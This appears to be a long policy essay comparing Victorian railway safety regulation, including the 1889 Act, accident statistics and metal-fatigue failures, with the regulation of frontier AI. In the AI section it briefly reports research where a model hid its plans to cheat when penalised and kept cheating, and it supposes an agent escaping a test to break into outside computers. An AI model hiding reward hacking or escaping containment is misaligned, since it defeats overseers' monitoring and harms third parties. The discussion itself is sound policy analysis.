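Hutchinson also tested a similar train on the same hill. He divided it and bumped the rear part in the same way, and the hand brake in the last van held all ten vehicles. He concluded that either the guard had not fully applied the brake on the day or a passenger in the crowded van had interfered with it. Elliott bore most of the immediate blame, because he had called the guard out to place stones without making sure that the brake would hold. He had also gained nothing by dividing the train. By Hutchinson's estimate, the excursion could not have left the next station before 10.55,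 and by then the following train could have arrived and pushed it over the summit.

Hutchinson wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision despite Elliott's mistake. He was less definite about the block system, which would have reduced the number of deaths but not stopped the runaway. The Board already required block working on new lines, but this one had opened in 1864, before that requirement, and nobody had been able to impose it since.

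### What the Act of 1889 required

The President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, had promised a Bill on brakes if Hutchinson found that automatic brakes would have prevented the disaster. His first Bill also covered block working, better couplings between vehicles and the replacement of dangerous level crossings with bridges. On 23 July he told the Commons that he had met "very large and persistent opposition", according to Hansard. Hansard records that a narrower Bill, with block working, interlocking and brakes in its first clause, reached its second reading in the Commons on 2 August, and that the minister presenting it in the Lords called the power over brakes probably the most important and the rest mostly "matters of detail". The Bill became law on 30 August, seventy-nine days after the collision.

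The measure on couplings, which would mainly have protected railway workers, had been dropped. Byles notes that these workers had to wait until 1900 for an Act that let the Board of Trade make rules for their safety.

The Act that the UK Parliament passed in 1889 allowed the Board of Trade to order a railway company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and fit continuous brakes to its passenger trains. The brakes had to meet five requirements that closely followed the Board's circular of 1877, so the companies had had twelve years' notice. Each order set a time limit. The Board had to hear the company first and consider how much traffic the railway carried, and it could allow exceptions.

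If a company disobeyed, the Board had to apply to the Railway and Canal Commission, a specialist court, which could order the company to comply. The Act did not set a daily fine. Companies needed only the Board's certificate to borrow for the work, at up to 5 per cent interest. The new debt could rank ahead of a company's existing debentures, which made it easier to sell. These borrowing terms were sensible, since a poor railway might otherwise have been unable to obey.

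Byles notes, for example, that the Board could excuse a company from strict block working where the layout made it impossible, and that it allowed some passenger trains to include a limited number of vehicles without brakes. The Board still had no general power to make a company carry out the recommendations in an accident report.

### The Great Northern of Ireland under its order

Advice and returns could do little with a company that lagged behind, such as the one that ran the Armagh train. In July 1889, according to Hansard, that company had block working on only 23 of its 518 miles, and none of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements. Hicks Beach admitted that he could not even make it put a brake van at the back of every train.

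The company was slow to change after the disaster. According to Hansard, it extended block working to only sixteen more miles during 1890. It may have been waiting for its order, which gave it eighteen months from 20 November 1890 to finish the block system, interlocking and brakes. The Board let it raise £60,220 for the work, about £111 a mile, or roughly a tenth of what the average Irish railway had earned per mile in a year in the 1850s. Hicks Beach would not promise to take the company to the Commission if it missed the deadline, though he said it would be his duty to see that it obeyed. By 1910, Byles could take it for granted that existing passenger lines had all the required equipment.

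### Voluntary frameworks for AI

AI companies are now somewhere between the returns of the 1870s and the orders of 1889. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In these frameworks, a developer lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It explains how it will test for them and promises extra safeguards if a model has them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

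These promises have changed some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI also held itself to its own standards when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a company can rewrite its framework. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's best choice depends partly on what the others do, as it did when railway companies chose brakes.

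Some of this is now binding, because SB 53 lets California seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. That goes further than the returns of the 1870s but falls well short of an order under the Act of 1889, because the developer still decides what to promise in the framework. The London and North Western could have complied with a law like SB 53 by publishing a framework that recommended its own superintendent's brake.

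On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

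Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A company could make a model much more capable this way without making it any better at predicting text.

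Kaplan's objection is serious. The Newark engineers measured the distance a train took to stop, which was what mattered to anyone standing on the track. Perplexity is closer to the London and North Western's count of fitted carriages, since a company could keep within the limit while the danger grew. Still, the two companies started faster than the railways. In August 1877 the Board complained that railway companies had apparently not even tried to agree on what a good brake needed to do. But the OpenAI proposal has no means of dealing with a company that refuses to join or breaks its word.

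### Bury's arguments today

The argument that rules hold back improvement is stronger for AI than it was for railways. The brake conditions of 1877 were still accepted practice in 1910, whereas a test of AI models can become useless within a year. This is a good reason not to write a specific test into a statute. It is a weaker objection to the method Parliament used in 1889, giving a department power to issue orders with time limits and exceptions, although the Act itself fixed the brake conditions.

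Bury's fear of a regulator that merely repeats what managers tell it is also more justified now. By 1877 the Board's officers had investigated railway accidents for more than thirty years, and the state had run its own brake trials. Governments have far less experience with frontier models. But the Board's officers had learned on the job, so a government that waits for enough expertise before it starts may wait a long time.

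Whether regulation divides responsibility depends on what a company gains by complying. Early versions of SB 813, a California bill of 2025, would have given AI developers a defence in some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them. This would have divided responsibility in much the way Bury feared. The Act of 1889 contained no such defence.

His claim that the safety device might itself be dangerous also deserves to be taken seriously. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about plans to cheat, it sometimes learned to hide the plans and kept cheating. A law that required developers to apply such penalties would have made their models harder to monitor. Lawmakers could avoid this sort of mistake by comparing rival methods under the same conditions, as at Newark, before deciding which to require.

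### Liability instead of inspection

Bury's alternative was to let the courts deal with careless companies. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use its own knowledge to prevent them, and the state does not need to understand the technology in advance. George Leeman, the chairman of the North Eastern Railway, told the Commons in 1879 that safer working would reduce the "ugly item of compensation". But companies had been open to claims under Lord Campbell's Act for forty-three years by the time of Armagh, and the prospect of paying compensation had evidently not given all of them enough reason to improve.

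AI companies face similar claims. A new European directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could sue the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide.

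Liability is probably a weaker deterrent for AI developers than it was for railway companies. A passenger in a wrecked carriage knew which company to sue and could usually show how the injury had happened. Someone harmed through an AI system may not know that a model was involved, and the developer may be unable to explain what the model did. A developer also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from taking the largest risks.

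In the Lords debate of 1877, the Duke of St Albans accepted much of Bury's case but thought a company should face punishment whenever it put lives or property in danger, even if no loss followed. Such a rule could have applied to the three-minute intervals at Brighton before anyone died in Clayton Tunnel. It could also cover an AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. But the state would have to learn of the danger to enforce the rule, and it could not rely on injured people to bring the case.

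## Did the railway Acts make travel safer?

Rail travel in Britain became far safer for passengers between the 1840s and 1910, probably in part because of the Acts. It is hard to say how much they contributed, because Parliament never introduced a rule in a way that would let anyone measure its effect. The Board of Trade nevertheless claimed success within eighteen months of the Act of 1840.

### The collision figures of 1842

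Overtaking collisions fell from seventeen in eight months to five in the next nine. In a report reprinted by The Peel Web, the Board's railway officers called this fall "too great to be the result of accident". They gave no calculation, but a simple one supports their conclusion.

Suppose that nothing had changed, so that each of the 22 collisions was equally likely to happen in any of the seventeen months. Each then had a chance of 8/17 of falling in the first eight, and about ten of the 22 should have done so. The chance of seventeen or more is

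P = Σ C(22, *k*) × (8/17)^*k* × (9/17)^(22 − *k*), summed from *k* = 17 to 22

where C(22, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* collisions out of 22. The answer is about 0.4 per cent, or one in 260. This flatters the officers a little, because they singled out overtaking collisions after seeing the figures. If they had half a dozen kinds of accident to choose from, the chance that at least one would show so sharp a fall was a little over 2 per cent.

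So luck is a poor explanation, but the inspectors' advice isn't the only alternative. The Board gave the advice after a run of collisions, and an unusually bad spell tends to end even if nobody acts. Nobody can tell how unusual this one was, because the count starts in August 1840, when companies first had to report. The first period also included a whole winter, with its fog and long nights, while the second included a whole summer and only part of a winter.

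Traffic also changed as new lines opened, but this probably helps the Board's case, because more trains should have meant more collisions. The companies were also learning, and better drivers are less likely to run into the train ahead. The same report says that drivers' misconduct was causing fewer serious accidents, and attributes this to longer experience, companies' efforts to raise the standard of their drivers, and prosecutions.

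The Board's case would have been much stronger if it had compared lines that put up fixed signals with lines that did not, since both had the same winter.

### Passenger deaths per journey

The best available long-term measure is the number of passengers killed in train accidents through no fault of their own, relative to the number of journeys. The Annual Register blog reprints a return for the first half of 1847 that shows 14 such deaths in 23.1 million journeys. Adams puts the death rate of 1847 to 1849 at five times that of 1878. Viscount Bury's totals for 1872 to 1875 give one death per 12 million journeys, although Hansard records his figure as one per 11.5 million.

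*Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) reproduces calculations that J. Holt Schooling published in *The Railway Magazine* in 1903. A local newspaper item, *The Railway Death-Rate* (Wellingborough & Kettering News, 1891), covers 1890. The bookseller Alibris carries an extract from a 1919 book, with figures that fit the years 1901 to 1910. Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, has a report on 1909.

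| Period | Passengers killed | Million journeys per death | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847, first half | 14 | 1.7 | The Annual Register blog |
| 1847–49 | Not given | About 4.7 | Worked out from Adams |
| 1859–69 | Not given | 10.7 | Adams |
| 1872–75 | 155 | 12.0 | Hansard |
| 1877–81 | About 160 | 17.9 | Farnworth |
| 1890 | 18 | 45.4 | Wellingborough & Kettering News |
| 1897–1901 | About 73 | 75.6 | Farnworth |
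| 1901–10 | 176 | About 70 | Worked out from Alibris |
| 1909 | 1 | 1,265 | Papers Past |

A passenger at the end of the century was about one-sixteenth as likely to die on a given journey as a passenger in the late 1840s. Errors in the returns could hardly explain so large a change, since companies could not easily hide the death of a passenger in a wreck.

The improvement is much harder to connect with the Act of 1889. The number of journeys per death grew by about 4 per cent a year between the late 1840s and 1872–75. It then grew by roughly 7 to 8 per cent a year between 1872–75 and 1877–81, when companies only had to report on their signals and brakes, and continued at about that pace until 1897–1901. After 1900 the average stopped improving. On these figures, deaths per journey fell no faster after 1889 than in the decade before.

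The equipment required under the 1889 Act can't explain why deaths fell between 1889 and 1890. The Armagh accident alone killed 80 people in 1889, while only 18 passengers died in train accidents in all of 1890. But the Great Northern of Ireland, whose train crashed at Armagh, didn't receive its order to install the equipment until November 1890. As in 1841, the state had acted after an exceptionally bad spell, so deaths were likely to fall anyway.

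A few disasters dominate all these averages. Adams gives one death in 5.5 million journeys for 1874 and one in 50 million for 1877. According to The Spectator (1909), no passenger died in a train accident in 1908. If one more accident as bad as Armagh had happened between 1897 and 1901, the rate for those five years would have been one in 36 million instead of one in 75.6 million.

### Fewer trains running into the one ahead

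The block system should have prevented collisions between trains following each other on the same line, so its effect ought to be visible first in those accidents. Of the 71 accidents the inspectors investigated in 1856, the Board of Trade counted sixteen as collisions of this kind. Excluding those that happened during shunting leaves eleven, or about 15 per cent of the total. Adams put only 5 per cent of the British accidents investigated between 1874 and 1878 in this group. The largest companies were rapidly extending block working in those years. In America, where few railways used the block system, he put the share at 30 per cent.

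This is better evidence for the equipment than the overall death rate is. It isn't conclusive, because Adams grouped collisions at stations separately. These made up 40 per cent of the British total and must include some that the Board would have counted in 1856 as collisions between following trains. Adams considered the comparison with America almost worthless for exact purposes, because the American list came from a trade newspaper.

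### Massachusetts, France and the rest of America

Adams found one passenger death per 14.5 million journeys in Britain for 1870 to 1877, and one per 13 million in Massachusetts for 1872 to 1879. If government inspection had been the main thing keeping passengers alive, Britain should have been clearly safer than places with no inspection or a different system of it. The British returns left out journeys on season tickets, whereas Massachusetts counted each annual ticket as 626 trips, so Adams had added 19 per cent to the British total. Without that correction, Britain would have had about one death per 12.2 million journeys, and Massachusetts would look slightly safer.

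French railways had one death per 13 million journeys between 1859 and 1869, compared with one per 10.7 million in Britain. Adams did not apply his season-ticket correction here, because he could not tell how the French had counted. If the correction applies, the British figure becomes one death per 12.7 million journeys or so, almost the same as the French. Trains on the Continent ran more slowly and under much stricter regulation than British ones.

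The rates were so similar under such different arrangements that it is hard to give the inspectors most of the credit. Companies everywhere had other reasons to avoid wrecks. For example, a collision at Revere, Massachusetts, in 1871 cost the railroad responsible more than half a million dollars.

But the match with Massachusetts depends heavily on which years are counted. Adams left out 1871 on the grounds that the Revere collision had changed how the state's railroads worked. With that year included, 51 passengers died in 303 million journeys, or one death per 5.9 million journeys. Nearly all the deaths in the other eight years came from one accident, at Wollaston in 1878. Massachusetts also had some public oversight, since Adams had investigated both disasters as a state commissioner.

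It was also an unusually safe part of America. The 1880 census figures reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2008) show 269 million passengers carried nationwide and 61 killed through no fault of their own. That is one death per 4.4 million journeys, about four times the British rate. By 1900 Schooling thought American rail travel was nearly eight times as dangerous as British, but he warned that American journeys were longer and that the American figures may have included passengers who caused their own deaths.

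Britain achieved its lower rate on far busier tracks. In 1900 about fifty trains a day passed over the average mile of British railway, compared with twelve in the United States, so British trains had many more chances to collide. This suggests that British signalling prevented many collisions. The comparison with America is weaker evidence for inspection before opening, which should have reduced bridge failures. Adams counted 29 failures of bridges, tunnels and similar works in Britain from 1873 to 1878 and 165 in America, but America had more than four times the mileage. The difference per mile was fairly small, unless the newspaper list missed many failures.

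### Railway workers

Passengers killed in train wrecks made up a small share of railway deaths. The series above includes only 18 of the 1,076 deaths in 1890. Workers fared much worse, and the equipment required in 1889 could do little to protect them. A minister told the Commons in March 1896 that moving vehicles had killed 232 railway workers since the previous August, only four of them in train accidents (Hansard). The rest died in other ways, such as being struck while working on the track or crushed between wagons.

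Deaths among railway workers did not fall later in the decade. Hansard's *fatalities among railway servants* gives 473 deaths in 1894 and 501 in 1897, and Hansard gives 490 for 1898. Over the same period, passengers had some of their safest years on record. The Board did begin to investigate more of the workers' deaths, from 8 in 1894 to 116 in 1898.

Averages across the whole workforce also obscure how dangerous some jobs were. A pamphlet in NZETC's *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout* cites official figures showing that one in seventeen brakesmen and goods guards and one in eighteen shunters were injured in 1889. It also prints one set of working hours averaging nearly 93 a week over sixteen fortnights.

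Parliament passed no law specifically about railway workers' safety between 1825 and 1893 (Esbester, 2006, *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere*). Court decisions had made it very hard for injured workers to win compensation, so the companies lacked the financial motive to protect workers that they had to protect passengers. An Act of 1900 let the Board make safety rules for railway work, and it issued rules in 1902 and 1911. Moving trains and vehicles killed 390 railwaymen in 1911 and 420 in 1913, according to Hansard (1914), compared with an average of 468 a year from 1894 to 1898. This modest fall came only after the law dealt with the dangers railwaymen faced at work.

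Injury figures are not a useful measure of safety over the same period. Esbester's *I heard the sound of the train* gives the total killed or injured as 16,166 in 1899 and nearly 30,000 in 1913. Much of the increase probably came from a 1906 change that required companies to report more minor injuries.

### The American coupling law

The American experience is closer to a proper test. To couple two cars under the old system, a brakeman stood between them as they came together and guided a link into place by hand. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required railroads in interstate commerce to use power brakes and to fit couplers that locked on impact, so that nobody had to stand between the cars. Congress gave railroads until 1898 to comply, and federal regulators extended the deadline to 1900.

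Federal returns show that roughly 430 workers were killed while coupling cars in the year to June 1893, and fewer than 200 a year by 1902, although the workforce had grown by about a third. Some railroads had begun to fit automatic couplers before the Act, so it can't account for all of the decline. But the deaths fell in the kind of accident that the couplers were meant to prevent, which is hard to attribute to general progress.

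The overall death rate among railway employees hardly changed. *Railroad Accidents* (Richards, 1906) reports that 3,632 were killed in the year to June 1904, or about one in 360. In 1893 the rate had been about one in 320. A regulator who looked only at total deaths might have concluded that the Act had failed.

British inspectors had known about the danger for decades. Captain Galton wrote in his report on 1856 that couplings ought to be self-acting, but that altering so many existing vehicles would be very expensive and difficult. As with brakes, no company could easily make the change alone.

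Workers did not always welcome protection. Massachusetts required railroads to hang light guards across the track before low bridges, to tap brakemen riding on the train roofs and warn them to duck. Adams writes that the taps annoyed the brakemen so much that they kept destroying the guards, and the state had to make this a crime. Counting the guards companies installed would have overstated the benefit.

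### Did the law lead or follow?

Historians disagree about how much the state controlled the railways. Esbester cites Terry Gourvish, who sees strong government control as a distinguishing feature of British railway history, and Geoffrey Alderman and Philip Bagwell, who describe how effectively the companies resisted it in Parliament. Esbester's own research complicates both views. The companies began a safety campaign for their workers in 1913 because they feared new legislation, so the threat of a law influenced them even though Parliament never passed it.

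The Act of 1889 mostly required what the biggest companies were already doing. Ten of them had block working on most of their lines by the end of 1878. The Great Northern of Ireland, however, had almost none in 1889, so the law clearly came before the practice there. The national death rate shows no change of pace after the Act, perhaps because most passengers travelled with large companies that had already bought much of the equipment. A big improvement on a few backward lines would barely affect the average. The returns of the 1870s probably did more for most passengers than the orders did, although the large companies might have been slower without the threat of compulsion.

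Galton would have been sceptical of the orders, since his report on 1856 made much the same case against compulsion as Bury did in 1877. But he also found that only three of the 71 accidents in 1856 came solely from circumstances nobody could have guarded against. He wanted an impartial officer to hold public inquiries, since managers were unlikely to expose their own mistakes.

William Galt, a member of the Royal Commission of 1874, drew a different conclusion, which Adams summarises. He argued that companies had in effect become insurers of their passengers. They paid damages when somebody died, but saved far more by not buying safety equipment.

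The Great Northern's costs suggest how this could happen. It could borrow £60,220 under the Act, and at the maximum rate of 5 per cent, interest came to about £3,000 a year, before the wages of any extra signalmen. The Lewes jury's award of £9,750 for one death would have covered that interest for more than three years. But a quiet Irish line could go many years without a fatal accident, so its directors might reasonably have expected to save money by waiting. Its passengers would then have remained at risk even if the courts worked well.

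### What an AI regulator would need to count

To find out whether its rules work, an AI regulator would have to start counting incidents before the rules take effect. The Act of 1840 introduced inspection and accident returns together, so the Board had no earlier returns to compare with those made under inspection. Requiring companies to report incidents for a year before a new safety requirement would avoid this problem, provided that they had time to get used to reporting. Otherwise, a rise in reported incidents caused by better reporting could be mistaken for a decline in safety.

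It would also need to know how much people use the systems. In February 1857 Galton could not work out a passenger death rate for the previous year, because the companies had not sent in their traffic figures. For AI agents, the equivalent might be the number of tasks they carry out or the hours they run, broken down by what they have access to. The figures should include models used inside the developer's own company, because leaving those out would repeat the problem with season tickets.

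The risk also looks different when measured per journey than when measured per year. William Farr calculated in the 1860s that a passenger had less than one chance in eight million of dying on a journey, which he took to last about half an hour on average. At that rate, someone who spent a whole year on trains would have had about two chances in a thousand of dying. Running an AI agent day and night is more like spending that year on trains than like asking a chatbot one question.

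Safety figures can be compared over time only if definitions stay the same or the regulator runs the old and new ones side by side for a while. In figures printed in Hansard (1999), British passenger casualties fell from 1.81 per million journeys in 1995–96 to 0.46 the next year. The drop reflected new reporting regulations, which came into force in April 1996, rather than a fourfold improvement in safety.

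The regulator should record the kind of failure and who was harmed, since total deaths would have hidden both the success of the American couplers and the neglect of British railwaymen. It should also record when each developer adopted a safeguard, and check that the safeguard stayed switched on. If developers adopt it at different times, the regulator can compare them over the same months, as the Board could have done with fixed signals. This would be weak evidence with only a handful of large developers, so it may be better to introduce some safeguards to one group of users at a time.

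Disasters will be too rare to show whether a safety rule works. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) estimates a rate of 0.17 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns a year, even though none had happened for twelve years. It uses records back to 1967 and estimates how often such accidents happen separately from how many people each one kills. Frontier AI has no fifty-year record, so it is more important to count smaller events, such as an agent getting into an outside computer without permission.

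Even counts of such events would be hard to interpret without knowing how much work the agents did. Suppose a regulator counts twelve in the year before a rule and six in the year after. If agents did the same amount of work in both years, the test used on the collisions of 1842 gives a 12 per cent chance of a fall at least that large by luck alone. If they did twice as much work in the second year, the chance is about 0.4 per cent.

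## Railway failures that engineers could not explain at the time

Tyler explained the collision between Conway and Bangor with one line of arithmetic, and the Board of Trade's officers could account for many other accidents almost as easily. Broken metal was much harder to explain. Axles and girders sometimes failed under loads they had carried safely for months, and leading engineers disagreed about why. After the worst of these failures, governments had to decide what to do while the engineers still disagreed.

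### The axle at Versailles, 1842

On 8 May 1842, a crowd was returning to Paris by train from Versailles, where the fountains had played for the king's birthday. According to Adams, the train was so long that it needed two locomotives. An axle on the first locomotive broke at speed, the locomotive dropped onto the track, and the second ran up over it. Three carriages piled on top and caught fire with the passengers locked inside. Adams gives 52 or 53 dead, and Kiel University's teaching page *Fatigue* gives at least 55, but the fire made an exact count impossible.

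Axles were breaking on other railways too. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) mentions an engineer who by 1854 had seen a collection of hundreds, if not thousands, of broken axles.

Most engineers believed, reasonably from what they could see but wrongly, that months of jolting had turned the fibres in the iron into weaker crystals. A new bar of wrought iron looks fibrous where it is torn apart, whereas the broken axles showed bright grains. But iron is crystalline from the start, and a sudden break exposes the crystals.

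William Rankine, a Scottish engineer in his early twenties, questioned this theory within about a year of the accident. Petroski (2007), in *Why Things Break*, summarises the paper that Rankine gave to the Institution of Civil Engineers in 1843. Rankine argued that the theory was hard to prove, because the grains might have been there when the axle was new. He paid more attention to the axle's shape. Axles usually had abrupt steps where a thick part met a thin one, and he wanted the diameter to change gradually.

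Rankine was close to the right explanation. The cause was metal fatigue, in which a part breaks after many repetitions of a load too small to break it in a single application. An axle is especially prone to this because it bends slightly under the vehicle's weight as it turns. Hillmansen and Smith explain in *Assessing Fatigue Crack Growth in Railway Axles* that with each turn a point on the surface goes from compression to an equal tension. A sharp step in the axle concentrates the stress in one place, where a tiny crack can start. The crack grows gradually until too little sound metal remains to carry an ordinary load, and the axle snaps.

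August Wöhler, who was in charge of rolling stock on a Prussian railway, fitted axles with a device that scratched the amount of bending onto a zinc plate, and took measurements over 22,000 kilometres of running. The greatest force he recorded was only 1.33 times the force from the stationary load, so violent shocks could hardly be the whole explanation. But an axle bends with every turn of the wheel, and a wheel one metre across turns about 318 times in a kilometre, so over 22,000 kilometres an axle would bend some seven million times.

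From 1860, Wöhler published the results of tests in which machines repeatedly loaded axles and metal samples until they broke. In 1870 he estimated that an iron axle would break only after many millions of repetitions at a stress of 160 Prussian hundredweight per square Prussian inch, or about 115 megapascals. This is roughly a third of the stress needed to break wrought iron in a single pull. He also found that the range of stress mattered more than its peak. A connecting rod, which alternates between tension and compression, therefore had to be stronger than a roof beam that is only ever in tension, by a ratio of nine to five.

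Wöhler complained that people had blamed crystallisation, "earth magnetism and other dark notions" before they would believe that the axles were simply too weak. But he could not see what was happening inside the iron either. According to James (2014), the crystal theory was completely discredited only in 1903, by observations of cracks under the microscope.

Governments and transport operators acted without waiting sixty-one years for an explanation. After Versailles the French government restricted the use of four-wheeled engines on passenger trains and told companies to stop locking passengers in, though Adams wrote in 1879 that locked doors were still the custom in Europe. Neither measure required anyone to know why the axle had broken. Schütz notes that by 1853 some operators of horse-drawn mail coaches followed an even simpler rule of replacing every axle after 60,000 kilometres, which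 required only a record of when axles tended to fail.

German railways later limited the load on an axle according to its material and diameter, and regulated the curve where its diameter changed. In 1876 Wöhler proposed official strength requirements for iron and steel. German and Austrian steelmakers protested fiercely, but without success.

### The Dee Bridge, 1847

The bridge over the River Dee at Chester carried the railway from London towards Holyhead. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, was one of the most respected engineers in Britain. He crossed spans of nearly 100 feet with cast-iron girders, although cast iron resists crushing well but cracks easily when stretched. Cast-iron beams were seldom longer than about 35 feet, so he placed three end to end and clamped them together with wrought-iron rods. Railways had found this design reliable since about 1830, and engineers had gradually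 extended it to longer spans with smaller safety margins.

Major-General Charles Pasley, the government's chief railway inspector, approved the Dee Bridge in the autumn of 1846. The following May, a girder broke under a train and five people died. Pasley probably had little to notice, because the bridge followed a pattern that had worked for sixteen years and nobody yet knew how much repeated loads weakened cast iron.

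One of the men who painted the bridge told the inquest that he had used a ruler to measure a girder sagging 5½ inches under a train. Petroski adds that this girder later broke and was replaced. The company seems to have treated the break as a repair job, when it was also a warning about every other girder of the same design.

Stephenson said the train had derailed and struck the girder sideways, but eyewitnesses contradicted him. The coroner would not let the jury find him negligent, but the jurors blamed his design. They said the girder was too weak for fast trains, feared that the hundred or so similar bridges "all are unsafe", and asked the government to find out whether they were.

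The Railway Commissioners, who ran the Board of Trade's railway work from 1846 to 1851, had a locomotive driven over the spans that were still standing. The girders bent less under a moving train than under a stationary one, which one would not expect from the jury's verdict, but the structure vibrated noticeably. The Commissioners' investigators concluded that repeated heavy loads damaged cast iron.

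A royal commission then tested full-sized girders and confirmed in 1849 that repeated loading weakened them. It also reported "a peculiar crystalline fracture", which seemed to support the crystal theory. The commissioners were wrong about how the weakening happened, but this hardly mattered to a bridge engineer, who mainly needed to know how far to stay below the breaking load.

The Board eventually required cast-iron girders on new lines to be able to carry three times the permanent weight of the bridge plus six times the heaviest moving load. But the requirement did not apply to bridges already in use, and some of those still broke. The collapse of one at Inverythan, in Aberdeenshire, killed five people in 1882.

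Engineers still disagree about why the Dee bridge failed. Workmen had recently spread five inches of ballast on the wooden deck to stop embers from the engines setting it alight, and the extra weight may have been too much. The deck also rested on one side of each girder, so a passing train would have twisted it, and for some decades most engineers thought that this had made the girder buckle. Peter Lewis, a specialist in failed materials at the Open University, suspects that a fatigue crack grew from a decorative moulding along the girder. The moulding's sharp corners would have concentrated the stress, much as Rankine's abrupt steps did on an axle. Parts of the broken girder disappeared in the river, so engineers will probably never settle the question.

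### The Tay Bridge, 1879

Thomas Bouch's two-mile railway bridge at Dundee was the longest in the world when it opened in 1878. On the night of 28 December 1879, its tall middle section, more than half a mile long, fell in a gale while a train was crossing. Everyone on board died, 75 people by the traditional count.

Major-General Hutchinson, who later reported on the Armagh disaster, inspected the Tay Bridge in February 1878. He ran heavy locomotives across it, measured how far it bent, and passed it, recommending a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. He also wrote that he would like to watch a train cross in a high wind, but the bridge fell before he had done so.

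The Board had no requirement about wind. Bouch told the court of inquiry that he had made no special allowance for it, although Petroski gives a design figure of 10 pounds per square foot. Engineers in France and the United States commonly allowed about 50. Wind was therefore less mysterious than fatigue, since a British inspector could have learned of the danger from foreign practice, though no rule required him to look into it.

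The court's three members agreed that the iron columns had many flaws, that the builders had not tied the girders down securely against the wind, and that the whole structure shook when trains crossed. They could not agree on what had brought the bridge down. William Barlow, the president of the Institution of Civil Engineers, and William Yolland, who had once kept the Ballynahinch line shut, wrote that they could not say for certain how the structure had failed. Henry Rothery, the chairman and the only one of the three who was not an engineer, called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained" and blamed Bouch.

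The evidence that wind alone destroyed the bridge is weaker than popular accounts suggest. The engineer Benjamin Baker surveyed the damage around Dundee and concluded that the wind pressure had not exceeded 15 pounds per square foot. He was a witness for Bouch and so had a side to defend, but a photograph taken soon afterwards does show tall mill chimneys still standing. A bridge designed for 10 pounds per square foot with a normal reserve of strength should have survived several times that pressure.

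That photograph was one of a series the court ordered from a local photographer a week after the accident. In 2002 Lewis published an analysis of high-resolution scans of the prints. The scans showed many broken lugs, the cast-iron projections that held the piers' diagonal bracing. The foundry had cast the bolt holes instead of drilling them, which left them tapered, so each bolt fitted loosely and pressed on a small area. Some of the broken surfaces had the pattern that a fatigue crack leaves as it advances. Lewis argues that passing trains broke one lug after another over nineteen months, and that the piers swayed more as they lost their bracing, until they collapsed when a fast, heavy train crossed in a strong wind.

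Other engineers have calculated that the gale alone could have caused the failure, so the cause is still disputed. Lewis could make his case only because the court had paid for photographs, which contained evidence that no one at the time knew how to interpret.

Without waiting for agreement, the Board of Trade appointed a committee on wind pressure, which in 1881 recommended that engineers assume 56 pounds per square foot and make a bridge four times as strong as that required. Baker built the Forth Bridge to this rule. He also set up boards to measure the wind there and found lower pressures on a large board than on a small one, which suggests that 56 pounds was more than the wind would ever exert on a whole bridge. This caution probably used a good deal of extra steel. If Lewis is right, the committee also addressed only part of the problem, but bracing strong enough for 56 pounds would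 have needed much stronger lugs, which would have been slower to crack.

### Steam boilers and software

Nancy Leveson, an American software safety specialist, found a similar history in steam boilers. Her essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* dates from the early 1990s and was reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. He opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers used them anyway. Their engines were more powerful and economical, but the boilers began to blow up, especially on steamboats.

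Engineers soon knew a great deal about what steam did in an engine's cylinder, but much less about the boiler, including how pressure built up inside it and what corrosion did to the metal. They added valves to let out steam and lead plugs that would melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson argues that this happened because the designers did not understand the process they were trying to control and had badly misjudged the conditions in which people would run and maintain the engines. Engineers did not properly understand how boilers make steam until well after 1850.

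She thought engineers risked repeating this with computers by putting software in charge of dangerous machinery before they knew enough about how to make it safe. She wanted them to keep introducing it, but "at a speed that does not expose people to undue risk".

Leveson's comparison works well as an example of technology being used before it is understood, but it is less encouraging about the remedy. In 1852 the US Congress required inspectors to test steamboat boilers by filling them with water at more than their working pressure. Inspectors needed no theory of explosions to do this, because a boiler that holds a high pressure will normally hold a lower one on the same day. Software offers no such assurance, since a program may handle a thousand difficult cases correctly and fail on an easy one that nobody tried.

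### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

Since 2011 the Cambrian lines in Wales have used a signalling system that replaces trackside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. The screen shows the speed limit, and the equipment enforces it. In October 2017 the coastal part of the route had seven temporary speed restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

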